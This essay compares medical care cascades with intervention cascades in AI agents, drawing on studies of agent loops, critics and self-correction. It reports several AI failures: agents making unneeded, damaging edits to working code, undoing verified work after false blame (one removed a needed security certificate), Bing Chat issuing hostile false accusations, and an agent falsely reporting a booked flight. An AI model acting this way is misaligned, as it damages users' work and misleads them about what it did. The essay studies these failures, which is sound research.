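# Intervention cascades in autonomous AI agents, compared with care cascades in medicine

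## Care cascades and agent task loops

An intervention cascade is a chain of events in which one intervention makes further interventions more likely. The older example is the care cascade in medicine, where an odd test result leads to another test, which carries its own risks, and the patient ends up being treated for something unrelated to the original visit. AI agents can fall into a similar pattern. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. An agent repairing a single file may break a second, repair that too, and end up changing a part of the system that nobody asked it to touch. The people or programs that supervise an agent can also start a cascade when they correct a run that was going well and then have to correct what follows.

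### The cascade in medicine

The idea goes back to Mold and Stein (1986), in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They described an initiating factor followed by a process that "proceeds stepwise to its full, seemingly inevitable, conclusion". Researchers still use this wording, for instance in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*. The word "seemingly" is important because nobody in the chain has to continue, even though continuing looks like the only responsible thing to do at each point.

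In 2002 the physician Richard Deyo applied the idea to medical technology and gave more specific triggers for such chains: an unnecessary test, an unexpected result, or the anxiety of a patient or physician. In his account, these lead to ill-advised testing or treatment that can cause avoidable harm. His examples included small hormone-gland tumors that turn up on scans of the head or body, irrelevant abnormalities on spine images, and unwanted aggressive care at the end of life, which can escalate without any stray finding.

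*The $50 000 Physical* (Rothberg, 2020) describes a complete care cascade that began with a checkup. Rothberg's father, who was 85 and in good health apart from a few long-standing conditions, went to a new physician. The physician felt his abdomen, thought the aorta was too prominent and ordered an ultrasound. The aorta was normal, but the pancreas looked suspicious, so he had a CT scan. The scan showed a normal pancreas but also a liver lesion that strongly suggested cancer. The father decided to pursue the matter no further, but a daughter persuaded him to see a specialist, who wanted a biopsy. The lesion was a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and the biopsy made it bleed so badly that he needed ten units of blood. He received morphine for the pain, then could not empty his bladder, and went home with a catheter.

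Rothberg, a physician, is frustrated that every step after the first examination was appropriate. A suspected aneurysm warrants an ultrasound, and a liver lesion of that kind warrants a biopsy. Only skipping the abdominal examination would have prevented the outcome, and US guidelines did not recommend feeling for aneurysms anyway, because the method is generally inaccurate. Rothberg presents this as a single anecdote, but it is enough to show that a cascade does not require a string of bad decisions.

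A care cascade is a chain of medical services in which the result or effect of each step prompts the next. Under Deyo's narrower definition, the later steps must also be ill-advised. The wider definition matches the usage of Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), who asked physicians in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* about any additional care, from telephone calls to treatment, that followed an incidental finding (an actionable result unrelated to the reason for the test). Physicians also use the terms "iatrogenic harm", which is harm caused by medical care, and "cascade iatrogenesis". Hofer and Hayward (2002) applied the latter term, in *Are bad outcomes from questionable clinical decisions preventable medical errors?*, to a hospital patient with several illnesses who suffered complications from her providers' decisions. A series of scans that all come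 back clean is still a care cascade, even if it does the patient no harm.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code to newcomers. The program around the model sends it the request, instructions and a list of tools. The model cannot yet see the README, so it begins with a tool call, a structured request for the program to do something, in this case run a command that prints the file. The program runs the command, adds the printed text to the model's earlier input, and queries the model again. The model can then request an edit, read the result, and so on. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. Before then, it may make hundreds of tool calls. The main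 product is often the changed code on the user's machine, with the closing message little more than a notice that the work is over.

The ordered record of the agent's actions and observations on one task is its trajectory. In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), the trajectory after $t$ steps is

$$\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)),$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ is the observation that the environment returns. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution, its policy $\pi$, which depends on the user's task $x$ and on the trajectory so far:

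$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t).$$

The task stays the same while the trajectory grows, so late in a long run the agent may be responding largely to the results of its own earlier choices. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also includes the agent's written reasoning in the trajectory, when available, so at step 30 the agent may still be reading a mistaken diagnosis it made at step 3.

Earlier actions also affect later ones by changing the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, or trajectory, of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic warns that because agents change the environment as they go, their mistakes can propagate and compound. Anyone repairing a run has to deal with the transcript and the environment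 separately, because fixing one does not by itself fix the other. Restoring a damaged file, for instance, leaves the error message in the transcript.

Some systems add a critic, a second model that watches the agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple one. Whenever their critic estimated the probability of failure to be above a set threshold, usually 0.6, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to what the agent would read next.

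### Two ways to draw the comparison

The comparison with medicine comes out differently depending on who stands in for the clinician.

In an action cascade, the agent corresponds to the clinician, and the files, accounts or systems it changes correspond to the patient. The agent's actions create the states it then acts on. Suppose an agent is asked to make one failing test pass. It upgrades an outdated library, and the test passes. But the new version formats dates differently, so two other modules now fail. The agent edits both, but one of the edited modules no longer matches the database, so the agent starts to alter the database. Each step responds to a real failure, much as the CT scan followed up a real irregularity on the ultrasound. A reviewer who looked at only one of the steps might well approve it.

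In a correction cascade, the supervisor corresponds to the clinician and the agent to the patient. Corrections from outside the agent lead to more corrections. Vasudev and colleagues saw this when their critic intervened at the start of a task. A single rollback often led the agent to drop an answer that was already correct and begin an unnecessary search, which triggered the critic again, until all three allowed interventions were used. They call this a cascade but argue purely from engineering, so the medical comparison is an inference.

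*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such chains. An intervention can change the agent's later states and actions, as well as later opportunities to intervene, so its effect depends partly on how the supervisor handles those opportunities. Among other quantities, the paper estimates the effect of intervening once and then never again, which it labels "no-treatment continuation". The term is clinical because the method builds on micro-randomized trials, a design that came out of mobile health research. This link between the two fields is published, but it concerns how to measure an intervention and does not extend to cascades.

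People can set off something similar without any critic. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, describes a journalist who questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat about its earlier errors and got hostile replies with further false accusations. Among systems with little autonomy, the most common form of failed intervention (25 of 42 incidents) was an agent that continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user pushed back. Some of these may not be correction cascades, because an agent that carries on may simply have ignored the correction. In the Bing exchange, however, the questioning itself seems to have drawn out new errors.

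Action cascades and correction cascades need different remedies. The obvious ways to limit an action cascade are to prevent the agent's first unneeded step and to restrict what it may change. Closer supervision could well help too, but it is the cause of a correction cascade. In a correction cascade the patient is the agent itself, which can sometimes resolve its own error by carrying on (researchers call this self-recovery), so a supervisor who waits may find the problem gone. Waiting does not help when the patient is a database that the agent has broken. Real runs can also mix the two kinds of cascade. A critic's false alarm may push an agent into changing a file it would otherwise have left alone, and the repairs to that file may then become an action cascade, which the critic takes as further proof of failure.

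Some AI papers, including *Alignment Backfire* (2026) and Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), use "iatrogenic" for harm they attribute to alignment, the training and other measures intended to make models safe. This claim is about the lasting effects of those measures on models' behavior, and its truth doesn't depend on whether interventions during a task form chains.

### Where a cascade begins and ends

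An agent run becomes a cascade when the agent takes further steps because an earlier intervention created or uncovered a problem that was not part of the task. A looser definition, under which each action only has to respond to the observation before it, would cover every agent run. An agent that converts forty files to a new format may take two hundred steps without a cascade, because all of them were part of the job from the start.

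Step counts are therefore a poor guide to cascades, because a run can be long and expensive without one repair making the next necessary. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which examines coding agents, reports that failed attempts involved on average 3.5 times more steps than successful ones. But much of that length came from flawed reasoning that kept the agents in loops, and in complex projects some agents spent many rounds trying to reproduce the fault, often before any repair began.

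An agent that keeps repeating one failed call is stuck, which is a simpler problem than a cascade. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless loops to a feedback path that no effective limit covers, and common agent frameworks already offer such limits. If the call returns the same error each time and changes nothing, repeating it leaves the environment no worse, and a cap on attempts deals with the problem. A cap will also halt a cascade, but it may halt it halfway through, when the agent has upgraded the library and the modules that relied on it are still broken.

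An intervention cascade requires someone or something to detect a problem, real or apparent, and intervene. A fault can spread between systems without any such reaction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes failures in sensors or tools whose corrupted results pass through later steps and compound into severe deviations. Each later component simply processes the bad input it receives.

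*The Impact of a Laboratory Error on a Patient's Well Being* (Correia, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a laboratory mistakenly tested a woman's urine instead of cells from her thyroid nodule. The sample contained atypical cells, so her physician ordered CT scans and referred her to urologists, who inspected her bladder with an endoscope and repeated the urine test. Everything came back negative, but for three months she was anxious and ate poorly. The mistake gave her doctors a reason to carry out the later examinations but did not corrupt any of them. These two effects are harder to separate in agents because, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out, bad outcomes can become "evidence" for the agent's later reflection and learning. An agent that acts on such evidence is trying to fix a false problem created by the original error.

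Some cascades do good. In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, about nine in ten physicians had at some time seen a cascade lead to a clinically important finding they could act on, such as a cancer or a chronic disease, though slightly more had seen one that did not. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* acknowledges that a well-chosen test can start a cascade, as well as a low-value service, which is a test or treatment whose expected benefit does not justify its cost or risk for that patient. The same should hold for software, where an agent that follows a failing test into a shared function may find a bug that has been corrupting records for months.

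Helpful and harmful cascades can look alike while they are happening. If the lesion in Rothberg's father had been cancer, the ultrasound, scan and biopsy would have given surgeons a chance to remove it, and his physicians would have had the same reasons for ordering each one. Researchers can tell whether a first step tends to help only by comparing many patients who had it with similar people who did not, as they have done with electrocardiograms before surgery.

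## How a chance finding or false alarm starts a cascade

A healthy person who has enough tests will get an abnormal result because of how laboratories define "normal". They commonly measure a large sample of healthy people and set the range so that 95% of the sample falls inside it, as Jørgensen and Lind explain in *Blood tests* (2022). The other 5% are also healthy, but laboratories that use this range will flag their results.

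### How false positives add up

Suppose each test has a probability $a$ of flagging a healthy person, and the tests are independent of each other. All $n$ tests then come back normal with probability $(1-a)^n$, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A blood count and a general chemistry panel can together include twenty measurements.

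Test results can be correlated. Two liver enzymes tend to rise together, for instance, so false positives cluster in fewer people than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that patients are healthy, and some are not. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* reports on 87 primary care physicians who recorded why they ordered laboratory tests. The 1,163 patients with results averaged 9.9 tests each, and 64% had at least one abnormal value, well above the 40% that the formula gives for healthy people. Illness presumably accounts for much of the gap. But the physicians ordered most of the tests to exclude a disease (62%) or to reassure the patient (20%), and for 43% of patients they thought disease unlikely before they tested. An abnormal result in such a patient has a good chance of being false.

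Repeating one test over the years raises the chance of a false positive, just as ordering many tests at once does. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a stool test that correctly clears 98% of people without bowel growths. Among people who have no growths at 50, about 18% will get a false positive by age 74 if they take the test every two years, and about 30% if they take it annually. Compounding a 2% false-positive rate over the twelve or thirteen rounds of two-yearly testing would give 22 or 23%. The modelled figure is probably lower because some people develop growths along the way, and a positive result for them is no longer false.

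Some tests are ordered to repeat or follow up an earlier abnormal result. This was the main reason for testing 6.8% of the 2,572 patients in *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, a UK audit. Abnormal results were about as common in this group (49.4%) as in the whole sample (45.7%), so a repeat or follow-up test often leaves the physician with another abnormal result to explain.

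### When most positives are false

A test can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the disease is rare among the people who take it. Take a disease that affects 1% of a population, and a test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positives, about 15%, are true. In general, if $p$ is the share of people with the disease (the base rate) and $s$ is the share of cases that the test detects, the share of positives that are true is

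$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)a}.$$

If a physician gives the same test only to patients with suggestive symptoms, of whom one in five has the disease, the share of positive results that are correct rises to 82%. A physician who interprets a positive result the same way in both groups will investigate many healthy people in the first group. Physicians do tend to err in this direction, as *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports.

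The base rate can also change from one round of testing to the next. NHS-Galleri is a large randomized trial of a blood test that looks for many cancers at once. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that 58.0% of positive results were true in the first round, 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third. This decline fits the formula if the first round finds cancers that had built up unnoticed and leaves fewer for later rounds, though other causes are possible. The label "false" is also sometimes provisional. Of the 303 people whose first result the researchers had classed as a false positive, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds. The test may have detected some of these cancers early, while other diagnoses may have been coincidental.

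A false positive starts a cascade only if somebody acts on it. *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* compares two groups of patients who did not develop liver disease. Over the next six months, those with a falsely abnormal test averaged 10.5 consultations and 29.8 blood tests, against 8.6 and 19.8 for those with a normal test. By the study's estimate, 1,000 tests would produce 261 false positives, 496 extra consultations, 26 referrals and 209 extra appointments for blood tests. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since an abnormal liver test can reflect poor general health, so some of the extra visits might have happened anyway.

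The number of false alarms is a poor guide to how much physicians do in response, which depends a good deal on the next step available. In the model behind *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US*, lung screening and breast screening each produce 3.3 million false positives a year, but the lung results lead to about 260,000 invasive procedures and the breast results to about 33,000. Bowel screening produces fewer false positives, 2.1 million, but leads to 420,000 polyp removals.

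### Correcting a process that was fine

A false positive may disappear when someone repeats the test, but many clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, vary all the time around a steady average. Correcting each deviation, which statisticians call tampering, makes the variation worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this with a funnel held above a target. Marbles dropped through the funnel scatter around the target even when the funnel stays still. If the operator moves the funnel after every drop to correct for the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely.

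To see why, put the target at zero. On drop $t$ the funnel is at position $s_t$ and the marble lands at $x_t=s_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The operator then moves the funnel by $-x_t$, so its new position is

$$s_{t+1}=s_t-x_t=-e_t,$$

and the next marble lands at

$$x_{t+1}=e_{t+1}-e_t.$$

Each correction carries the last random error into the next result. That error and the new one are independent, so their variances add to $2\sigma^2$, twice the variance if the operator had done nothing. A high result also now tends to be followed by a low one, which makes a correction in the opposite direction seem necessary.

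Smaller corrections still add variance, but less of it. If the operator corrects only a fraction $k$ of each miss, the variance settles at $2\sigma^2/(2-k)$, so correcting half of each miss raises it by a third.

One recognized form of care cascade is tampering, in which a physician adjusts treatment in response to random fluctuations in a clinical measure. Suppose a patient's blood pressure readings vary around a steady average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the physician changes the dose after each reading by enough to cancel the deviation. The standard deviation rises to about 11. Real doses act less precisely, but partial corrections also increase the variation. The physician may also come to believe that the changes work, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even if the dose stays the same, so a higher dose will appear to have brought the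 pressure down.

This assumes that the average is stable. If the patient has stopped taking the tablets, the average has changed and leaving the treatment alone is a mistake. A doctor usually cannot tell from one reading whether the average has changed, but often can from several.

### Why physicians follow up what they find

Ganguli and colleagues surveyed US internists about these decisions in early 2019. They emailed 991 members of a standing panel of the American College of Physicians and weighted the 376 eligible responses (a 44.7% response rate) to resemble the college's national membership. According to some earlier estimates they cite, up to 52% of radiology and laboratory tests produce an incidental finding.

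Almost all the physicians surveyed (99.4%) had experienced a cascade after an incidental finding, and 39.3% had been through one as a patient. Much of the extra care was minor, such as telephone calls with patients, which 21.7% reported at least weekly, and repeated tests, which 14.7% reported as often. But most had also seen a cascade lead to a new invasive test (77.2%), an emergency department visit (54.8%) or a hospital stay (50.6%). More physicians saw cascades without an important finding at least once a month (31.1%) than saw cascades with one that often (14.8%).

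Most of the physicians (86.7%) said that cascades had harmed their patients. They most often named psychological harm (68.4%), the burden of treatment (65.4%) and financial burden (57.5%). Physical harm was less common (15.6%), and 0.2% reported a death. Many also reported harm to themselves through wasted time and effort (69.1%), frustration (52.5%) or anxiety (45.4%). In the most recent cascades the physicians described, harm to the patient or the physician was almost as common when the cascade had found something important (81.8%) as when it had not (86.5%).

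A third of the physicians (33.7%) thought that the test behind their most recent cascade may not have been appropriate in the first place. That leaves a majority of cascades that began with a test the physician still considered reasonable. Those who had looked into the finding could give several reasons:

| Reason for following up | Share of physicians |
|---|---:|
| The finding seemed clinically important | 59.1% |
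| Practice or community norms | 43.7% |
| Concern about a lawsuit | 30.8% |
| The patient asked for it | 20.1% |
| Another physician advised it | 19.5% |

About four in ten did not name clinical importance. Fear of a lawsuit has some basis, but not much. Almost a fifth of the physicians had faced a malpractice suit, and 11.4% of those had faced one over an incidental finding that nobody followed up, or roughly 2% of the whole sample.

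In 53.2% of cases, the physician knew of no guideline that covered the finding, and in another 8.1% a guideline existed but the physician did not follow it. In a companion study, the same internists read case descriptions, and 62.4% said they would test further when they had no evidence to guide them, according to MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma*.

In the survey, each extra point on a six-point scale of discomfort with uncertainty was associated with 23% higher odds that a physician reported personal harm from cascades, though the confidence interval starts at no effect. The survey did not establish that physicians who are less comfortable with uncertainty order more follow-up tests. They plausibly do, since another test is the obvious way to relieve doubt, but confirming this would require records of what they ordered.

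Some physicians said a cascade had changed their testing habits. After a cascade that uncovered something important, 33.5% said they were more likely to order the same initial test again. The share who said they were less likely to order it was 31.4% after a cascade that uncovered nothing and 30.1% after a harmful one, so about 70% did not report cutting back even after harm. Learning from useful findings in this way is also risky, because one lucky find is little evidence that the test is worth ordering for the next patient.

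These figures come from physicians' memories, not medical records. Ganguli and colleagues warn that people remember emotionally striking events best, so the survey would overcount useful and harmful cascades and miss many unremarkable ones. Physicians with strong feelings about cascades may also have been more likely to respond. The percentages are shares of physicians, not tests, so a figure such as 99.4% doesn't measure how often a given test sets off a cascade.

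### Models that keep looking for bugs

An AI agent that reviews code is like a physician who screens healthy people, because much of what it examines has nothing wrong with it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked what happens when a language model looks for bugs in a program, applies its own fix, and then examines the result as if for the first time.

The experiment used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 human submissions to each, some correct and some not. The submissions were C++ programs with a median length of about 40 lines. Hidden test cases, 23 per problem on average, determined whether a program was correct. The models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were given neither the tests nor any earlier version of the program. Each was told in the prompt that it was an expert programmer and that the code "may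 or may not contain bugs", but not what the program was meant to do.

In one setup the model rewrote the whole file, and in the other it named the most important bug, if any, and replaced only the affected lines. Wang-Lin and colleagues ran both setups at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable output, and at 0.7, which adds randomness. A run could last up to 100 rounds.

For each setup they measured the repair rate $\alpha$, the probability that an incorrect program is correct after the next round, and the damage rate $\beta$, the probability that a correct program is incorrect after the next round. The rates at temperature 0 were:

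| Original program | Model | Edit | Repair rate α | Damage rate β |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | Gemini | One bug at a time | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Correct | Gemini | Whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Correct | Qwen | One bug at a time | 0.041 | 0.424 |
| Correct | Qwen | Whole file | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Incorrect | Gemini | One bug at a time | 0.023 | 0.261 |
| Incorrect | Gemini | Whole file | 0.101 | 0.073 |
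| Incorrect | Qwen | One bug at a time | 0.004 | 0.440 |
| Incorrect | Qwen | Whole file | 0.019 | 0.063 |

Runs that began with a correct program also have a repair rate, because the model could break the program and later repair it. Damage was more likely than repair in every row but one. The exception was Gemini rewriting whole files in runs that began with an incorrect program, where it repaired 10.1% of incorrect programs per round and damaged 7.3% of correct ones. At temperature 0.7, damage exceeded repair in all eight cases, although the gap was small for whole-file edits, where both rates were below 2%.

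In many runs at temperature 0, the model made a change, later reversed it, and would have repeated this cycle forever if the experiment had not stopped when a version recurred. In one example, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and changed it back in the next round, each time confidently explaining why the existing line was wrong. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the user got working code depended on when the loop stopped.

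Cycles were more common and longer when the model fixed one bug at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that rewrites the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas one that changes a few lines may need a second change to compensate for the first. To test whether the written reasoning that came with the small edits caused the cycles, they asked for the same reasoning before a whole-file rewrite, and concluded that the edit format was the cause. The cycles closely resemble Deming's funnel, in that the model responds to a problem that does not exist, and its edit leaves the program in a state that prompts the opposite edit. This comparison is an inference, and the mechanisms differ because the model's edits contain no random error at temperature 0.

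Wang-Lin and colleagues also compared Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on programs it confidently judged buggy and programs it confidently judged clean. The average difference gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model worked, a technique called steering. Subtracting it stopped all editing, so every correct program survived but no incorrect program was repaired. Adding it made Qwen edit more, until it began trying to replace lines that did not exist in the file. In a small demonstration with the direction subtracted, Qwen judged the text correct in a program that printed "Hello, Word!"

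Steering seems to work like moving the cutoff of a laboratory test. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more disease, and it doesn't make the test better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. The steering direction tracked the model's classification of a program as buggy, which was often wrong, so the direction could not be used to detect real bugs.

### What the rates imply over many rounds

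If the repair and damage rates stayed constant, a short calculation would give the share of correct programs in the long run. Let $q_t$ be the share that is correct after round $t$. The next share consists of correct programs that escaped damage and incorrect ones that the model repaired:

$$q_{t+1}=(1-\beta)q_t+\alpha(1-q_t).$$

The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, at

$$q^*=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

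With the rates in the first row of the table, $\alpha=0.062$ and $\beta=0.293$, the long-run share of correct programs is $0.062/0.355$, or about 17%, regardless of how many were correct at the start. If all of them are correct at first, 71% are correct after one round, 27% after five and 18% after ten.

The 17% is an illustration, not an experimental result. The calculation assumes that all incorrect programs are equally easy to repair, but the table shows that they are not. When Gemini fixed one bug at a time, its repair rate was 0.062 in runs that began with correct code and 0.023 in runs that began with incorrect code. One likely reason is that a model can repair its own damage by undoing its last edit, which doesn't fix a programmer's original mistake. At temperature 0, the experiment also ended each run once a version of the code recurred, so the rates exclude the endless repetition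 that would determine the true long-run share.

Assuming constant rates is sometimes reasonable. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same equation to models that repeatedly revise their answers, and finds nearly constant rates across rounds with the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct. However, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy generally levels off after one or two rounds, and that in open-ended answers, models change right to wrong more often as revisions accumulate.

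The equation also shows when one more round is worth having. Repairs outnumber damage only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the share that is correct now. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this condition as a rule for when to keep iterating. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out how quickly it becomes demanding. When 75% of answers are already correct, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. At 95% it has to be more than nineteen times.

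This is the base-rate problem from medical testing. A test produces more true than false positives only if its detection rate, divided by its false-positive rate, exceeds the number of healthy people per sick person. The same condition determines whether edits improve a collection of programs, with correct programs in place of healthy people and incorrect ones in place of sick people. This parallel is an inference from the two formulas. Even in the one favorable row of the table, Gemini's whole-file edits would improve a collection of programs only if fewer than 58% of them were already correct.

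*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt. When asked to reconsider, it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones. It was about ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it had so many more right answers that its score fell slightly. Many of its reasoning traces ran into a length limit, so the exact numbers could differ with a higher limit.

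### Stronger models, tests and history

The models in the bug-fixing study were small, and few developers would let an agent edit code without telling it what the code is for. Wang-Lin and colleagues call for work with larger models and explicit goals. Some models also benefit greatly from a second look. Across the 29 openly available models that Zhang studied, revision without new evidence lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, but in only 10 of 28 on the mathematics problems and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many wrong answers to correct that its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points.

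Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested stronger models with proper tools. They took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the correct fixes, and then gave the reports to agents as if the bugs were still there. The right response was to leave the program alone, though an agent could add tests or comments. Across five models, agents changed the code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, even though they had a working test environment and the fix was the latest entry in the project history.

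Better evidence reduced the unneeded edits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 50% of cases when it had neither the history nor a ready environment, in 35% when it had both, and in about 27% when the project also contained a test for that specific bug. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini were roughly 48%, 40% and 30%. Agents that left the code alone had more often checked the history or tried to reproduce the bug first. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

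Agents sometimes changed the code even after recognizing that the bug was already fixed. When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 recognized in 79.5% of cases that the fix was already there, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. When also told to report a missing bug and make no changes, it recognized the situation about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents had a bias toward action and needed to be told that doing nothing could count as success. Physicians who cite community norms or lawsuits may be in a similar position, since they can doubt that a finding matters and still feel they have to act on it.

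The instruction also reduced edits when the code did need work. When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with an incomplete one, Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful edit in 29.3% of cases without the instruction and 18.7% with it. As with steering, part of the improvement came from the model editing less overall.

These results do not give a damage rate comparable to the 0.293 for Gemini, because Gloaguen and colleagues counted every unneeded change to the program, including many that leave it working. In 47.1% of the runs with unneeded edits that they analyzed, the agent had made at least one change with no meaningful effect on the program's behavior. Unneeded edits also accompany real repairs. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 programs and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote far more than the fix required. Telling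 the models to preserve the existing code reduced the excess by about a third and slightly raised the share of successful repairs.

Extra information does not always help. In an experiment by Reitich, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the model also received supporting material written by another model, it broke 100. Extra information seems to help when it bears on whether anything is wrong. Even tests do not fully settle that question. Wang-Lin and colleagues cite work by Gao and others, which found that new bugs are common when a model repeatedly writes, tests and revises code.

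A false alarm can also come from a critic or a mistaken colleague. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a verified correct state, or gave them one, and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could find evidence in favor of the work but could not check the accusation, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for more information. Across the 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). Stronger models generally did better, but GPT-5.6 Sol caused damage in 48.2% of runs.

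Weak models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it, whereas most of the damage from the strongest models came after they had found and cited evidence that their work was sound. Agents resisted the accusation with evidence about seven percentage points less often when they had completed and checked the work in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved records.

A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal of verified work lowered the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2% in the two models Mao and colleagues tested it on. Without such a rule, a single unsupported complaint could lead an agent to undo verified work. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement certificate and that the site could not offer secure connections without one, but it removed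 the certificate anyway. Secure connections to the site then failed, and somebody would have to repair them.

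## When the side effect of one step becomes the next problem

Unlike a false alarm, a prescribing cascade involves a real problem, but one that an earlier treatment caused. Rochon and Gurwitz (1997), in *Optimising drug treatment for elderly people*, use the term for a sequence in which a drug causes a side effect, and a physician mistakes it for a new illness and prescribes a second drug, which may have side effects of its own.

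Rochon and Gurwitz drew on three studies of people aged 65 or over in New Jersey's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes. Each study measured whether patients taking a certain drug were more likely than others to start treatment for a condition that resembles one of the drug's side effects.

| First drug | Side effect | Treatment that followed | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---:|
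| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Higher blood pressure | Blood pressure drugs | 1.66 |
| Thiazide diuretics, for blood pressure | More uric acid in the blood | Gout drugs | 1.99 |
| Metoclopramide, for reflux and nausea | Movement problems | Levodopa, for Parkinson's disease | 3.09 |

The thiazide figure is a ratio of risks, and the other two are odds ratios. All three associations were stronger at higher doses. Levodopa use did not clearly increase at the lowest doses of metoclopramide, while at the highest doses the odds were about five times as high, though that estimate is imprecise. Dose patterns can mislead, because sicker people may both take more of a drug and see physicians more often. The thiazide study has a better safeguard against this, because patients on other blood pressure drugs, who presumably also saw physicians regularly, were no more likely to start gout treatment than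 people on no blood pressure drug.

### From swollen ankles to a diuretic

One well-studied prescribing cascade begins with dihydropyridine calcium channel blockers such as amlodipine. About one in five US adults with high blood pressure takes one of these drugs, according to *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of ... Lower-Extremity Edema With Loop Diuretics*. Physicians like them because they benefit the heart, require no routine kidney or blood salt checks, and do not make patients urinate more.

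The drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries. It relaxes small arteries more than veins, so pressure rises in the capillaries between them and fluid seeps into the surrounding tissue, mostly around the ankles. Higher doses and longer use make the swelling more likely.

Swollen ankles are also a familiar sign of heart failure, and doctors usually treat that kind of swelling with a loop diuretic such as furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. But a patient whose swelling comes from amlodipine does not have too much fluid in the body as a whole. The diuretic does little to stop the leak, and it can cause dehydration, low potassium and dizziness on standing, so the patient now needs blood tests that amlodipine alone did not require.

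The patient also urinates more, which can look like a bladder disorder. Growdon, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Loop diuretics and subsequent use of urinary symptom medications in older adults*, investigated whether patients on loop diuretics go on to receive drugs for urinary symptoms, which would add a third drug to the chain.

The calcium channel blocker study covered 1.2 million patients who had started one of these drugs. It used prescription sequence symmetry analysis, which compares how many patients started a loop diuretic after the calcium channel blocker with how many started one before it. Patients used loop diuretics more than general prescribing trends or worsening blood pressure could fully explain, especially if they were on high doses of the calcium channel blocker. The study concludes that many patients got a diuretic when their physicians could have reduced or stopped the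 calcium channel blocker.

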